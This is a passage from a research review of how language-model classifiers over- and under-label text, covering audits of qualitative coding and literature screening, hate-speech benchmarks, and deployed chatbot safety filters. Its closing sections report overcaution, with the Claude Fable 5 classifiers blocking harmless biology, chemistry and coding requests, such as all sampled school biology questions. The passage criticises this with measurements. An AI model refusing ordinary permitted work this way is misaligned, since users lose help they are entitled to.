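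For each code, one researcher drew 60 positive labels at random and judged whether each email met the definition. The table compares this audit with an earlier test on 120 emails.

| Code | F1 in the test | Wrong labels in the test | Wrong labels in the audit | Misinterpretation | Meta-discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Involvement | 1.00 | 0% | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| Community Vitality | 0.83 | 17% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
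| Policy Compliance | 0.77 | 36% | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Cultural Alignment | 0.74 | 31% | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Technical and Market | 0.80 | 25% | 47% | 45% | 3% |
| Mentor Engagement | 0.83 | 22% | 53% | 52% | 7% |

The last two columns divide the audit errors by type, and some labels had both types. The percentages imply about 100 wrong labels out of 360, or 28%. This is not an estimate for the whole collection, because the audit took equally many labels from common and rare codes. (The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 54%, and its table gives 53%.)

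Misinterpretation, the error type closest to over-inference, means the model applied a code to something outside the code's definition, often despite an explicit exclusion. It contributed to about 82 of the 100 errors. Dunivin and colleagues did not count how many of these cases broke an exclusion rule and how many broke another part of the definition.

Meta-discussion means that an email debates a criterion without using it to judge the project. For example, someone might argue about whether Apache's rules really contain a certain requirement without saying whether the project meets it. The model tended to label such emails Policy Compliance. The codebook was partly responsible, since Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge that the original version did not make it clear enough that an email must use the criterion to judge the project. They later tightened the rule and added a second model call,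 with instructions based on both error types, to recheck positive labels. Excluding labels that were wrong only because of meta-discussion reduces the total number of wrong labels to about 82 of 360, or 23%, but hardly changes the figures for the two worst codes.

Both of those codes exclude emails that are on the right topic and use the right vocabulary but make no judgment about the topic, which may be why the exclusions were hard to apply. However, Community Vitality has a similar rule against counting a mere mention of a software release, and only 12% of its labels were wrong.

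### Why the test gave little warning

Half of the Mentor Engagement labels were wrong, despite a test F1 of 0.83. Dunivin and colleagues point out that they had enriched the test set by choosing emails likely to contain the codes. An enriched set has fewer near misses for each true case, which makes a model look more precise than it will be on the full collection. Emails in which people debated the criteria were also scarce in the early samples.

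The effect of enrichment alone can be estimated. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that belong in the category, $r$ the model's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi r}$$

The test results for Mentor Engagement imply that the model found 7 of 8 true cases and wrongly labelled 2 of the other 112 emails. About 7% of the test emails belonged in the category, compared with 4% in a later random sample of 150. With $r$ and $f$ unchanged, the lower share would raise the false discovery rate from 22% to about 33%. For Technical and Market, which was nearly as common in the random sample as in the test, the rate would rise only from 25% to 28%. The audit found rates of 53% for Mentor Engagement and 47% for Technical and Market, so the higher share of true cases in the test explains only part of the gap between the test and audit rates.

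The small number of positive labels in the test was probably at least as important. The model had labelled only 9 test emails as Mentor Engagement, 2 of them wrongly. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate is about 3% to 60%, which includes the 53% error rate found in the audit. The audit found 32 wrong labels out of 60, which gives a much narrower interval of 41% to 65%. For a rare category, researchers learn more about precision by checking a fixed number of positive labels than by labelling a general test set.

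For three of the six codes, a smaller share of labels was wrong in the audit than in the test. The largest drop was for Policy Compliance, from 36% to 20%. That code was also about twice as common in the later random sample as in the test.

Comparing label counts would not have exposed the problem either, because in the random sample GPT-4o applied Technical and Market to 4% of emails and the human coders applied it to 5%. About 47% of the model's labels for this code were wrong. Given that error rate, its F1 of 0.52 implies that it also missed roughly half of the true cases.

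### Audits from other projects

Two other audits concern literature screening, in which a model reads articles to decide which belong in a collection. In *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models*, Chauhan, Seidman and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of nudges, which change how people encounter a choice without restricting it. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, read about 81,000 articles and accepted about 12,000. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) compared models with human reviewers on 1,044 papers from six software engineering reviews.

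The remaining projects sorted other kinds of text. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini to label biomedical passages with concepts from a large catalogue of biological processes. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents write the posts, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag posts that revealed personal information about an agent's human owner. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from the terms and conditions of 31 online services into categories from an EU database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions.

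| Audit | Positive labels assessed | Who judged | Exclusion rule in the prompt | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | 197 accepted articles | One expert, blind to the model's output | Yes: reviews, policies, treatments, financial incentives | 56% |
| Mäntylä and colleagues, review on time pressure | 32 papers that at least one of two models included | Two reviewers, by consensus | Yes: the review's own criteria | At least 53% |
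| Mäntylä and colleagues, review on industry studies | 43 papers that all three models included | One researcher | Yes: the review's own criteria | 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | All labels on 500 passages | Earlier annotators; the researchers reread 20 passages | In part: a summary of the annotation guideline | 80%, or roughly 66% after correction |
| Luo and colleagues | 600 flagged posts | Two of the researchers | Yes: generic statements, the agent's own persona | 23% |
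| Ranucci and colleagues | 57 labels on 75 passages | One of the researchers, blind to the labels | Yes: abstract descriptions of moderation | 70% |

In the time-pressure review, the human reviewers accepted only 15 papers, so at least 17 of the models' 32 were wrong. Accepting a paper when either model accepts it also combines the wrong acceptances of both. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 20.2% against older human labels, but when they reread the apparent errors, they found that 17.3% were correct labels. Applying that share to all 500 passages gives the 66% figure. Ranucci and colleagues report a precision of 0.298 across 14 categories of harmful or illegal content, or 17 correct labels out of 57.

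The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the collections contained very different numbers of near misses. Chauhan and colleagues first cut about 8 million articles to 81,000 with a filter that gave extra points for terms such as "choice architecture" and "loss aversion", so it favoured articles that sounded like nudge research, whether or not they tested a nudge. Their sample implies that about 6,800 of the 12,000 accepted articles were not nudge studies, although they describe the collection as "high-precision".

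The rate of disagreement also varied by subject matter within a single project. Liu and colleagues found that 29% of their system's labels differed from the human ones on a catalogue of human disease traits, compared with 80% on a catalogue of biological processes. They attribute the gap to the biological process catalogue being newer and more finely divided.

### Inference beyond the text

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of how labels went wrong. They reread 20 passages with 104 apparent false positives, set aside the 18 that the passages supported, and sorted the other 86 by type of error.

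| Type of error | What happened | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Over-generalization | The model took one observation or outcome as proof of a whole process | 31 |
| Inferential overreach | The model added causal steps that the passage does not contain | 28 |
| Lexical triggering | A keyword led to an associated concept | 11 |
| Granularity mismatch | The model chose a concept that was too broad or too narrow | 11 |
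| Semantic scope shift | The model chose a concept from another branch, such as memory for learning | 5 |

In a typical case of lexical triggering, a passage is labeled "male gonad development" because it mentions the testis. Such cases make up only about 13% of the real errors, while over-generalization and inferential overreach account for 69%. Most errors therefore came from inferring too much from relevant evidence.

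The labelling system's design encouraged some of this. One prompt asked the model to separate concepts the passage logically required from those an expert could plausibly infer, and the system kept both, so the prompt may have allowed some inferences that the human judges considered excessive. Twenty passages are also too few to estimate how common each type is in general.

Papers that the models wrongly included in software-engineering reviews show a similar pattern. Mäntylä and colleagues' counts for each cause add up to 59 such cases. In 22, a model inferred a topic that the title and abstract did not support. In one review, for example, a model repeatedly assumed that a paper was about education when nothing in the abstract indicated it. In another 18, the paper was close to the topic but did not study it, as when an abstract cited time pressure as motivation but reported no evidence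 about it. Mäntylä and colleagues attributed only 8 cases to too much weight on keywords. One was a diabetes study that a model included in a review of women's participation in open-source software because the study mentioned open-source software for insulin delivery.

In the review of industry studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the main term especially broadly, treating almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that a study had taken place in the software industry. Accepting every paper that either this model or GPT-4.1-mini included would have yielded 228 papers. The human judge accepted 33, so at least 195 of the 228 (86%) would have been wrong. In the same review, a model also applied the term too narrowly, rejecting a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry.

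### Explicit rules that models broke

Some errors leave little doubt that the model had the relevant rule. Chauhan and colleagues told the model to reject review articles, but it accepted the protocol for a systematic review of nudges. Its explanation listed the types of nudge that the review planned to cover as if the article had tested them. The instructions also excluded policies and government measures, yet the model accepted a study of mask use in Panama. In its explanation, the model misapplied this rule, stating that the study was about individual behaviour and not policy. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that such explanations justify the label after the fact and do not show how the model reached it.

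Chauhan and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, on the full texts of the same 197 articles, with a further prompt to verify its answers. Its precision of 0.61 and recall of 0.65 imply that it accepted about 36 of the 111 articles that were not nudge studies, or 32%. The smaller model had wrongly accepted all 111 of these near misses, so they are a hard set, and the result is weak evidence about performance on ordinary articles.

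In the software-engineering reviews, a model included a paper on hardware testing even though the exclusion criteria listed that topic. The criteria for the same review also distinguished using AI to test software from testing AI systems, but both models included several papers on testing AI systems.

Misread exclusion rules can also cause under-labelling. One criterion excluded a paper if "The task studied is not a software development task." Mäntylä and colleagues found that one model often gave a correct rationale and then wrongly rejected the paper, probably because of the negation. Across all six reviews, they counted 59 wrongful inclusions and 49 wrongful exclusions, so the screening errors leaned only slightly toward over-inclusion.

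### Errors in the categories and the human labels

When a model and a human judge disagree, the model is not always wrong. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) propose a procedure for finding the source of a disagreement, which starts with checking what the written codebook supports.

| What the reviewer finds | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| The codebook clearly supports the human label | The model |
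| The codebook clearly supports the model, or similar texts have inconsistent human labels | The human labels |
| The entry is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the existing definition can settle the case | The codebook's wording |
| Settling the case would take a new criterion | An open question about the category |

The 18 labels that Liu and colleagues found to be correct belong in the second row. The meta-discussion errors in the Apache emails belong at least partly in the third or fourth row.

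The EU categories are a harder case because they overlap. One is a catch-all for any other violation of a platform's terms, which could cover breaking any rule in them. Its examples include nudity and age restrictions, which other categories also cover. When GPT-4.1 applied this catch-all, its label matched the annotator's only 12% of the time. Precision was much higher for categories that name specific conduct, such as harm to civic discourse (75%). Ranucci and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether the disagreements come from faults in the categories or from errors by the model or the annotator, who had no legal training.

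Over-labelling is easier to see by checking whether a passage fits any category at all. GPT-4.1 assigned at least one category to 60 of the 75 passages, but the annotator found that no category applied in 23 of those 60. The prompt instructed the model to assign no category to text that merely describes moderation in the abstract, explains how to report content or says that the platform follows a law. The model also had difficulty choosing the right category, with a recall of only 0.425.

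The disclosure audit has a smaller mismatch between the model's task and the judges'. The judges counted a flag as wrong if the post only repeated information from the agent's public profile, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never saw the profiles. Some of its errors were therefore unavoidable, and 23% is somewhat too high as a measure of how often it broke its instructions.

### Confidence and missed cases

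Luo and colleagues also asked the model to rate its confidence. The judges found 12.0% of high-confidence flags wrong (45 of 376), compared with 41.1% of medium-confidence flags (92 of 224). The prompt had told the model to answer no when uncertain, and the medium-confidence flags show that it did not always do so. In the toxicity experiments by Casanova and colleagues, confidence barely changed when the prompt contained the wrong definition. Confidence scores may therefore help to find doubtful labels under a given definition, even if they don't help to detect that the definition itself is wrong.

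Luo and colleagues kept only the high-confidence flags for their main analysis. The audit rates imply that the 9,601 flagged posts included about 7,500 real disclosures, about 2,000 of them flagged with medium confidence. Dropping the medium-confidence flags removed many errors, but also more than a quarter of the real disclosures the model had found.

This audit is one of the few that also checked many negative labels. The judges found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts, or 1.7%. That rate suggests about 580 missed disclosures among all 34,987 unflagged posts, with a 95% interval from roughly 200 to 1,250. The model over-labelled more often than it missed disclosures, wrongly flagging about 2,100 posts.

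The other projects offer less evidence on this point. The 360 labels in the Apache audit and the nudge articles were all positive, so neither sample could reveal texts that the first model had wrongly left out. Ranucci and colleagues checked only 15 passages without a category. Because audits of only positive labels can find over-labelling but not under-labelling, a collection of them will make models look more one-sided than they are.

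### How reliable the judges were

In several of these audits, a single person decided which labels were wrong. Tai and Li describe how much such judgments varied with a codebook on how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders agreed at 0.78 after several rounds of training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. One judge's reading of a difficult category can therefore differ considerably from another's, and an audit with one judge cannot measure that difference.

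The judge of the Apache emails also read GPT-4o's rationale before deciding. Dunivin and colleagues based the verdict only on the email and used the rationale to find the relevant passage, but they acknowledge that reading it may have biased the judge toward the model's view. That would make the reported error rate too low. However, the judge knew that every email in the sample had a positive label and was looking for errors, which could have raised the reported rate.

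Reading a model's reasoning can also help people correct their own mistakes. In the software-engineering reviews, the researchers sometimes changed their decisions because a model's rationale included something they had overlooked. In one case, both models had found a study mainly about time pressure that two reviewers had missed.

All of the audited models date from 2025 or earlier. The two audits with the most detailed error analyses, of the Apache emails and the biomedical passages, checked labels from 2024 models. None of the audits covers the models researchers would choose for a new project today.

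## Hate-speech benchmarks, where models over-label and under-label

On hate-speech benchmarks, models both over-label and under-label. A benchmark with a human label on every text reveals missed cases as well as wrong positive labels. It also lets researchers test several models on the same texts, so if one labels too much and another too little, the difference can't be because one was given more texts that fall just outside the definition.

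Many benchmark prompts give only the names of the labels, without definitions, so a benchmark score alone does not show that a model departed from a written definition.

### Opposite errors on the same tweets

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three open models with 7 billion parameters on six tasks from TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. The tasks were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. The table gives results for the two tasks with a harmful label, with the plainest of four prompts. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the model did not label.

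| Task | Model | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 60.4% | 5.1% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 53.3% | 6.5% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 3.1% | 72.9% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 16.5% | 31.2% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 18.1% | 26.3% |

The hate-speech test had 500 tweets, and human annotators labelled 215 of them hateful. Mistral's rates imply that it also labelled 172 of the other 285 as hate speech, so about 46% of its positive labels were wrong.

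Kotte's description of Zephyr as lenient and the other two models as overcorrecting fits each model on only one of the two tasks. Mistral and Qwen2.5 missed a larger share of offensive tweets than they falsely flagged. On hate speech, Zephyr made 68 errors in each direction, so its measured prevalence was exactly right at 43.0% even though it mislabelled 136 of the 500 tweets.

Kotte then varied the general instruction. One version described the model as deeply committed to safety and fairness, another described it as a deterministic labelling function, and a third told it to reason briefly before giving the label. The table shows the percentage of tweets each model put in the category.

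| Category and model | Human labels | Plain | Safety | Labelling function | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Zephyr | 43.0 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 47.0 |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate speech, Qwen2.5 | 43.0 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| Against abortion, Zephyr | 67.5 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| Against abortion, Mistral | 67.5 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 |
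| Against abortion, Qwen2.5 | 67.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 |

No prompt fixed all three models. Reasoning helped Mistral on both tasks but made Qwen2.5 worse on the abortion task. On that task, every model found too little opposition and overused the neutral label under every prompt. On hate speech, reasoning reduced Zephyr's miss rate from 31.6% to 20.2% and, judging by the figures, slightly reduced its false positives too. But Zephyr's prevalence estimate moved further from the true value, so a researcher who checked only prevalence would have rejected the better prompt.

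All four prompts instructed the model to label each tweet "non-hate or hate speech" without defining hate speech or giving any exclusion criterion, so Mistral's 60.4% does not measure how often it broke a written rule. Kotte cautions that the error rates may not hold for larger models.

### A model judge with a written definition

HateBench is a benchmark of 7,838 texts that language models wrote about identity groups, and researchers use it to test hate-speech detectors. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the United Nations definition of hate speech and had it relabel the texts. That definition requires an attack on a person or group because of religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. The prompt added that profanity does not necessarily make a text hate speech.

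The model disagreed with the human labels on 1,066 texts. It changed 748 from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate, and it called the remaining 48 "not applicable". Its false positive rate was about 18% and its miss rate about 8%. It leaned similarly on 900 newly generated texts that the researchers labelled themselves, changing 58 labels toward hate and 19 away from it.

This is better evidence of over-inference than the TweetEval results, but two of the prompt's four examples of hate conflict with its definition because they are personal insults that name no identity group. Mishra and colleagues found that examples can outweigh definitions, so GPT-5-mini may have learned from these two that general abuse counts as hate. Becker and colleagues do not report how many of the 748 texts were merely profane. Disagreements were also more common for texts written by OPT, an older open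 model (28.9%), than for those by Vicuna (7.0%).

### Missed hate speech in Bengali

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026). The study used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments, then compared the models with human annotators on 500 of them.

| Label | Humans | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
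|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Neutral sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |

On average, the models missed 79.9% of the comments that humans had labelled hateful. There were only 46 such comments, so a single model with that miss rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 89%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the models clearly under-labelled hate speech. They also over-labelled some comments, as the averages imply that about a third of their "hateful" labels went to comments that the humans considered harmless.

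Pramanik and colleagues attribute the models' under-labelling of hate to the instructions. In their guidelines, they told annotators to answer "No" on hate and sarcasm, and "Neutral" on sentiment, when a comment was very ambiguous or lacked context. They also prompted the models to prioritize neutral labels where appropriate. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the models without these instructions. The humans worked from the same guidelines and still found far more hate. Despite the neutral default, Claude labelled 231 comments negative, more than two and a half times as many as the humans.

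### Quotations and personal abuse in newer models

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four newer models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that includes many deliberate near misses. Some quote hate speech to challenge it, some use reclaimed slurs, and some abuse a person without targeting a protected group.

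The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, although the first prompt contained only the label names. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of these models may have trained on it. Even so, the scores are high enough that the error rates of the older 7-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to those of current models.

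Many of the remaining false positives closely resembled hate speech. MiniMax labelled 27 of 173 counter-speech texts containing quotations (15.6%) as hateful. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted but still used them as grounds for the label. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives on statements about Black people.

All four models were wrong on the same 26 cases, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of the 26, they labelled abuse with no protected target, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech. HateCheck's definition excludes such abuse, but the prompt did not include that definition. Wang and Song added it in a second run, but that run covered only sentences that name one of seven protected groups, so it did not test whether the definition would have corrected these 24 errors.

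The second run compared missed cases with and without a definition. Without it, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. With the definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps were 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but these reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek classed a threat to murder "that woman" as aimed at an individual, but called the same threat hate speech when it named any of the other six groups.

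The definition had a clearer effect on statements about immigrants. It lists national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 stopped flagging 13 hateful statements about immigrants, giving as its reason that the definition did not list immigrants. The benchmark counts these as new errors. Under a literal reading of the definition, however, Hy4's answers fit better than the gold labels, so Hy4 may have followed the definition more closely even though its accuracy fell.

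### What decides the direction

Kotte suspects that safety training contributes to both over-labeling and under-labeling, while Pramanik and colleagues suspect that it contributes to missed hate. Because the explanation fits either outcome, it cannot predict which error a new model will make. Kotte's three models also differ in several aspects of their training, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. The safety prompt reduced hate labels by 2.0 to 5.2 points for all three, but adding a sentence to a prompt is a poor substitute for changing the training.

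Models can also differ in whether they over-label or under-label memes as hateful. In *Beyond Hate* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 22% of harmless memes and missed 17% of hateful ones, a slight tendency toward over-labelling. The open-source models rarely flagged harmless memes but missed many hateful ones.

A default label probably encourages under-labelling but does not guarantee it. Luo and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer no when uncertain, and it still produced more false flags than missed disclosures. The effect of language is even less clear because the Bengali study did not test matching English comments with the same instructions.

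The breadth of the definition may matter more than either. The Bengali guidelines give a comment calling someone "useless" as an example of hateful content, whereas HateCheck excludes personal abuse unrelated to a protected group. A model whose concept of hate speech covers severe personal abuse but not mild insults would over-label on HateCheck and under-label the Bengali comments while applying the same standard to both. Published definitions also differ on implicit hate speech. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), only some state that hate speech can be implicit.

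Prevalence affects the direction of the total count even when a model's error rates stay the same. If $\pi$ is the true share of hateful texts, $r$ the model's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{measured prevalence} = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$$

The estimated share exceeds the true share whenever $\pi < f/(f + 1 - r)$. For Zephyr on hate speech, the threshold is 43%, which is why its errors cancelled out on a test set where 43% of the tweets were hateful. On a collection with 10% hateful tweets, the same error rates would give an estimate of 28%. For the Bengali labels, the threshold is about 1.3%, so those models would undercount hate in almost any realistic collection.

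Researchers can also remove a model's lean toward over- or under-labelling by moving the cut-off. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports results with each model's cut-off set so that it flags 7.5% of news comments, the same share as the human annotators. False flags and missed toxic comments are then equal in number, but the labels can still be poor. One labeller, listed as Sonnet-100, found 38.2% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the non-toxic ones. Because toxic comments were rare, about 62% of its flags were wrong.

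### Reclaimed slurs and a disputed category

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested what happens when a policy explicitly exempts near misses. They used 300 posts containing one of three slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes reclaim to express pride or friendship. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, returns the probability that a text violates a written policy. They ran it with its usual hate-speech policy, then added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

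The exemption lowered the average probability by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but Chance and Chang attribute the gain to the model flagging less overall, not to it distinguishing the two uses better. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). For the b-word, the probability fell more for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones. ShieldGemma dates from 2024, and newer models may apply such an exemption more selectively.

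The exemption is also hard to apply because it depends on who is speaking, which the text often does not reveal. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the annotators often disagreed even though they assumed that the text's author belonged to the targeted group. Agreement among community members was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, where 0 is chance. The annotators received no training, so a detailed codebook might have raised these figures. But in interviews they linked their judgments to personal history, whose influence a codebook would not remove.

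A majority vote turns such a split into a single gold label, and a model that disagrees with that label may agree with a large minority of annotators. Chance and Chang partly avoided this problem by comparing the scores from OpenAI's moderation system with the share of annotators who considered each post derogatory. Many reclaimed posts received higher hate and harassment scores than expected from that share, while many derogatory posts with the b-word received hate scores near zero.

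## Over-labelling in deployed safety filters and usage studies

Companies that offer chatbots run classifiers on live conversations to block dangerous requests or find misuse. A written policy serves as the codebook, and the typical near miss is a harmless question on a sensitive subject. Wrong labels affect users immediately, because someone with an ordinary question gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Outsiders have more trouble explaining these errors than those in research datasets, because the operator chooses the cut-off and seldom publishes the full policy.

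### Two ways to apply a written policy

One method turns the policy into training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are based on a "constitution", a list of permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and restricted kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic's model, Claude, uses the list to write many sample requests and answers of each kind, and the company trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. To reduce wrong refusals, it adds harmless queries written by a contractor.

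The permitted kinds of content serve as exclusion criteria, but the classifier learns them from examples. Changing a rule therefore requires new examples and retraining. When such a filter blocks a harmless request, the cause may be the rule, the examples illustrating it, the training or the cut-off for blocking.

Anthropic's prototype filter refused too many harmless queries. The improved version raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The difference was not statistically significant. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it was a share of all conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons or even chemistry. If 50 of the 5,000 had been about chemistry or biology and all 19 extra refusals had fallen among them, the filter would have blocked 38% of the conversations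 likely to come close to the prohibited category.

The other method gives the model the policy along with each text, as in most of the experiments described so far. ShieldGemma, the Google model from the tests on reclaimed slurs, works this way. So does gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that interpret a developer's own policy at the time of use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

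OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with the general-purpose models they came from and with two other OpenAI systems. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. The other two columns give F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and on ToxicChat, a public set of queries to a chatbot.

| Model | All policies right | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
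|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The 46.3% understates how often the model is right on a single policy. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right about 46% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. Training the models to reason from a policy added 11 to 14 points on this test. This is reasonable evidence that such training helps, though the gains on the two other datasets were much smaller.

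None of these figures shows whether the models over-label, because an F1 of 83% could come from 75% precision and 93% recall or the reverse. On ToxicChat, OpenAI also used a short prompt adapted from its own policies, so some of the errors may have occurred because that prompt differs from the standard used for the gold labels. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. Internally, the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner should assess.

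### Claude Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

The best-documented recent case of false flags is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 as its most capable generally available model. Separate classifiers screened for cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

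In the launch announcement, Anthropic warned that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough.

The model was unavailable from June 12 until July 1 because of US export controls, and it returned with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

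Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that Fable 5 immediately flagged his detailed request on safety grounds and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. The task was software engineering, although its description presumably contained a good deal of biology.

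An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried to measure the problem. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with the first 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
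| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture. The 43 blocked questions give an overall rate of 36%, but this rate mostly reflects the choice of subjects and would have been lower with more philosophy and less biology.

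In this test, the filter appears to have blocked coursework about as often as virology. It blocked 32 of 45 questions (71%) across school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, compared with 11 of 15 (73%) in virology. It blocked all 15 school biology questions, but with only 15 questions in each subject, the difference from virology could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.10).

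*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects reports from professional evaluators who ran into the same filters. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported about 35%, and Vals AI reported nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of those questions.

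These figures range from under 5% to nearly 100% for essentially one set of filters because the share of sensitive subjects differed so much. They measure blocks rather than errors, since nobody checked each question against Anthropic's rules. The cybersecurity results seem to conflict, with no blocks on the exam questions and almost complete blocking at Vals AI. The filter may have reacted to practical tasks but not to textbook knowledge, though neither source establishes this.

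Outsiders could make these counts only because the blocks were visible. Fable 5 also had a restriction on developing frontier language models, but at first users could not see when it was applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized and decided to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

### The August change and the current position

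Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported for The Next Web that the over-blocking had become a running joke by August. Some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) then announced a narrower filter. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

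Requests about interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology should now rarely trigger the filter. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain on very low-risk requests.

If the test traffic was comparable before and after, the 85% reduction means that at least 85% of the requests that used to fall back now get through. Most of the original blocks were therefore on requests that the new rules permit, unless the new filter misses many dangerous requests, which Anthropic's checks suggest it does not. Anthropic gave no rate for either version, so the figure does not show how many harmless requests still trigger the filter.

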